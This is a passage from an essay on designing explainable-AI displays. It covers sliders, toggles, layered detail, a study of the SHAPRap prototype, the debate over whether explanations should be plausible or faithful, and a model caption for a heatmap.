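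Advocates of interactive explanations argue that no fixed display can answer every reader's question. Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, notes that people find static explanations not transparent enough because they cannot investigate the factors behind a decision. Designers seem to agree, since 95 of the interfaces in the review by Cappuccio and colleagues were interactive and only 47 were not. However, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) finds that a substantial share of user studies still rely on screenshots, prepared texts or mock-ups. Results from these studies may not apply to a working interface.

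#### Sliders for clipping

A slider that sets the top of the brightness scale can restore information that a single clipped map loses. With the earlier pixels, which score 50, 10, 4 and 2, the first two are equally bright if the top of the scale is 10. When the user raises the top to 50, the first stays at full brightness and the second fades to a fifth of it, so the user can see that the first score is much higher. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a slider so that readers could make this adjustment themselves.

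The evidence that sliders help is weak, because the bird study by Panigrahi and colleagues found no significant preference for them and did not test clipping a full heatmap. It is unclear whether adjustable clipping helps people judge a model more accurately.

A slider also makes it easy to hide inconvenient evidence. A doctor who expects disease in one part of a retina could raise the lower cut-off until everything else disappears. Two doctors could also reach different conclusions from the same scan because they left the slider in different places. Starting every image at the same setting and showing the current setting beside the map would reduce these risks and would be easy to do.

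Similar problems arise with tabular data. *XALIGN* (2026) draws a grid with one row per feature, splits each feature's values into bins that the user chooses, and colours each cell by the average signed attribution. Suppose incomes of 30–40 thousand have an average attribution of −6 and incomes of 40–50 thousand have an average of +6, with equal numbers of people in each group. A single bin from 30 to 50 thousand would average zero, so income would appear not to matter in that range. Users can discover this by changing the bins, if they think to try it.

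#### Switching between the image and the map

A button that switches between the photograph and the heatmap solves the problem of blending, because each appears at full contrast. If both stay in the same position on the screen, the viewer can still tell which part of the photograph a bright patch covers. However, viewers have to remember one picture while looking at the other, which may be difficult with many small features.

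For radiologists, the more important benefit may be that a heatmap can start switched off, so they form their own impression of an X-ray first. A hospital could test this by having radiologists read the same X-rays with the heatmap initially on or off and comparing how often they accept the model's mistakes.

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends visually connecting each attribution to the patient's original measurements. In its example, a clinician who notices a high attribution can follow a line to the laboratory tests or vital signs behind it. This saves clinicians from searching for the data elsewhere on the screen, but they may need training to understand what the lines mean.

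#### Layers of detail

The ICO, Google PAIR, and Chromik and Butz all recommend showing the most important information first and offering more on request. The ICO suggests that a website could put the further layers in expanding sections, tabs or linked pages. In a music recommender that Chromik and Butz describe, a "Why?" button opened a bar chart, and a second button opened a scatter plot comparing several recommendations. The ICO also wants people to be able to discuss the decision with a competent human being.

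In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik tested a layered display for people without technical expertise. The prototype, SHAPRap, shows loan applications in a spreadsheet and colours each cell by its SHAP value, with red for features that raise the predicted risk of default and green for those that lower it. Box plots next to the spreadsheet show how much each feature value usually contributes across many applicants. Hovering over a cell, box plot or heading brings up a text description generated from templates.

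SHAPRap also marks untypical contributions with an orange warning circle. Suppose the middle half of the contributions from "no credit problems" lies between 2 and 6 points. This range is 4 points wide, and the software allows 1.5 times that width on either side, so the limits are −4 and 12. A contribution of 14 would get a circle. The circle is a warning not to generalise from this applicant, and it may indicate that the feature is interacting with another.

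Sixteen people with a graduate degree explored SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes. They then rated their understanding and predicted the model's output for six applicants using the box plots. Eleven said they understood at least which features mattered more, but only six of them had a smaller average error than random guessing. Six of the 16 participants did worse than guessing. Several liked the simple wording of the descriptions, while others found the display overwhelming, and one wanted a short summary of each application.

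As in the loan surveys, people's own reports poorly reflected how well they understood the model. The study can't show whether the layers or the written descriptions helped, because nobody used a plain SHAP chart for comparison. The quiz also used mostly typical applicants, so it barely tested the orange warnings.

Some other forms of interaction have better evidence behind them. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, which Chromik and Butz review, people could change the details of university applicants and see how a model's predictions changed. This improved comprehension but took more time. Showing numbers when people hovered also helped in the loan surveys by Kaufman and colleagues.

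Layering saves space, but it is a poor way to deliver a warning because many people will never see the deeper layers, just as most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked a source link. If a map failed a faithfulness test, the notice should appear beside the map, not behind a "More information" button.

### The dispute over matching expectations

Some guidance recommends displays that match what users already expect. Cappuccio and colleagues say explanations should resemble human reasoning, and *Unifying VXAI* lists agreement with human knowledge and intuition as a quality to measure. Critics object that such displays may only confirm what users already believe.

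The best argument for matching expectations is that a correct explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users couldn't understand technical explanations, even algorithmically correct ones, and asked for concrete examples linked to the care they provided. The paper suggests that users may gain more from an explanation that makes sense in context than from full detail about the algorithm.

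There is some experimental support for this view. In *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, Alqaraawi (2022) studied coloured dots that mark the patterns a vision algorithm has detected in a camera image. The dots could help people use an app if they were presented in the way people expected. An accurate display may therefore fail to help people if it is unfamiliar.

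The critics' best argument is that some models work in implausible ways, and an explanation should reveal this. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that measures of plausibility can give a faithful explanation a low score because the model relies on something odd. Developers who chose a method by such a measure would tend to reject methods that expose faults. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) explicitly criticizes the same kind of measure, noting that researchers usually measure plausibility by whether attributions fall on the right features or correlate with people's own choices.

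*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds an ethical objection. People ask for an explanation to understand how a system reached its decision, and do not want to be persuaded that the decision is right, even when it is. On this view, plausibility serves whoever provides the explanation. A bank might like its customers to find every rejection reasonable, even though some of them would have good grounds to complain.

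Optimising explanations for plausibility harms even readers who use plausibility sensibly. Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses, of which 80 are right. One heatmap method highlights a plausible sign of disease for 72 of the right diagnoses and 5 of the wrong ones. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis only if the map looks plausible will accept 77, and about 6% of them will be wrong. If a second method always highlights something plausible, the doctor will accept all 100, and 20% will be wrong. The second method's maps look better, but they no longer help the doctor tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

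This is why Jin and colleagues made informative plausibility their fourth criterion. Their version avoids most of the critics' objections because a method scores better if its maps look implausible when the prediction is bad. But it still can't be used to identify a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. If a classifier correctly diagnoses disease from a notch in the image, a faithful map will look implausible even though the prediction is right, and the map will score worse as a result.

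The two sides disagree more about content than about presentation. A display can match people's expectations without changing the scores, for example by using familiar terms, placing positive bars on the right or labeling a region "wing" instead of listing pixel coordinates. But choosing which features to highlight because people expect them to matter changes what readers learn about the model. The critics seem clearly right to object to that selection, but their argument doesn't rule out the changes in presentation.

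Cappuccio and colleagues advise choosing features carefully, because users may not find every feature meaningful. Leaving out a meaningless feature might make a chart clearer, but it can also conceal a fault, as it would with the notch in a retinal photograph, which means nothing to a doctor. A safer rule would be to group the unfamiliar features under one label and show their combined size, ideally with separate totals for positive and negative scores so that they can't cancel out.

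### A complete caption

Much of the information a reader needs fits in a short caption. This one is for an imaginary bird classifier:

> **Why the model scored "goldfinch" at 87%.** Blue areas raised the score, orange areas lowered it, and white areas had little or no effect. Integrated Gradients computed these effects by comparing the image with a black one, so it cannot highlight black feathers. The colour scale runs from −0.004 to +0.004 for every image in this set, and the strongest 1% of pixels, which fall beyond these limits, get the darkest colour. The highlighting passed a faithfulness test that used random model weights, but failed a deletion test because blurring highlighted areas lowered the score no faster than blurring random ones.

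The statement about black feathers is more useful to most people than the word "baseline", and the fixed scale lets them compare this map with the next one. Naming the replacement used in the deletion test matters because the same map might pass with black pixels instead.

After a failed test like this one, a company should probably not show the map to customers. A developer might still want to see it, for instance to check whether another method highlights the same areas. If the map had passed, a public version could show the first two sentences and the note about black feathers, and move the technical settings to a second layer.

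Researchers could easily test such a caption by showing people the same map with and without it, then asking which class the map explains, what a white area means and whether the darkest pixels are equally important. The last question would be the hardest, because the correct answer is that the map doesn't show whether they are.
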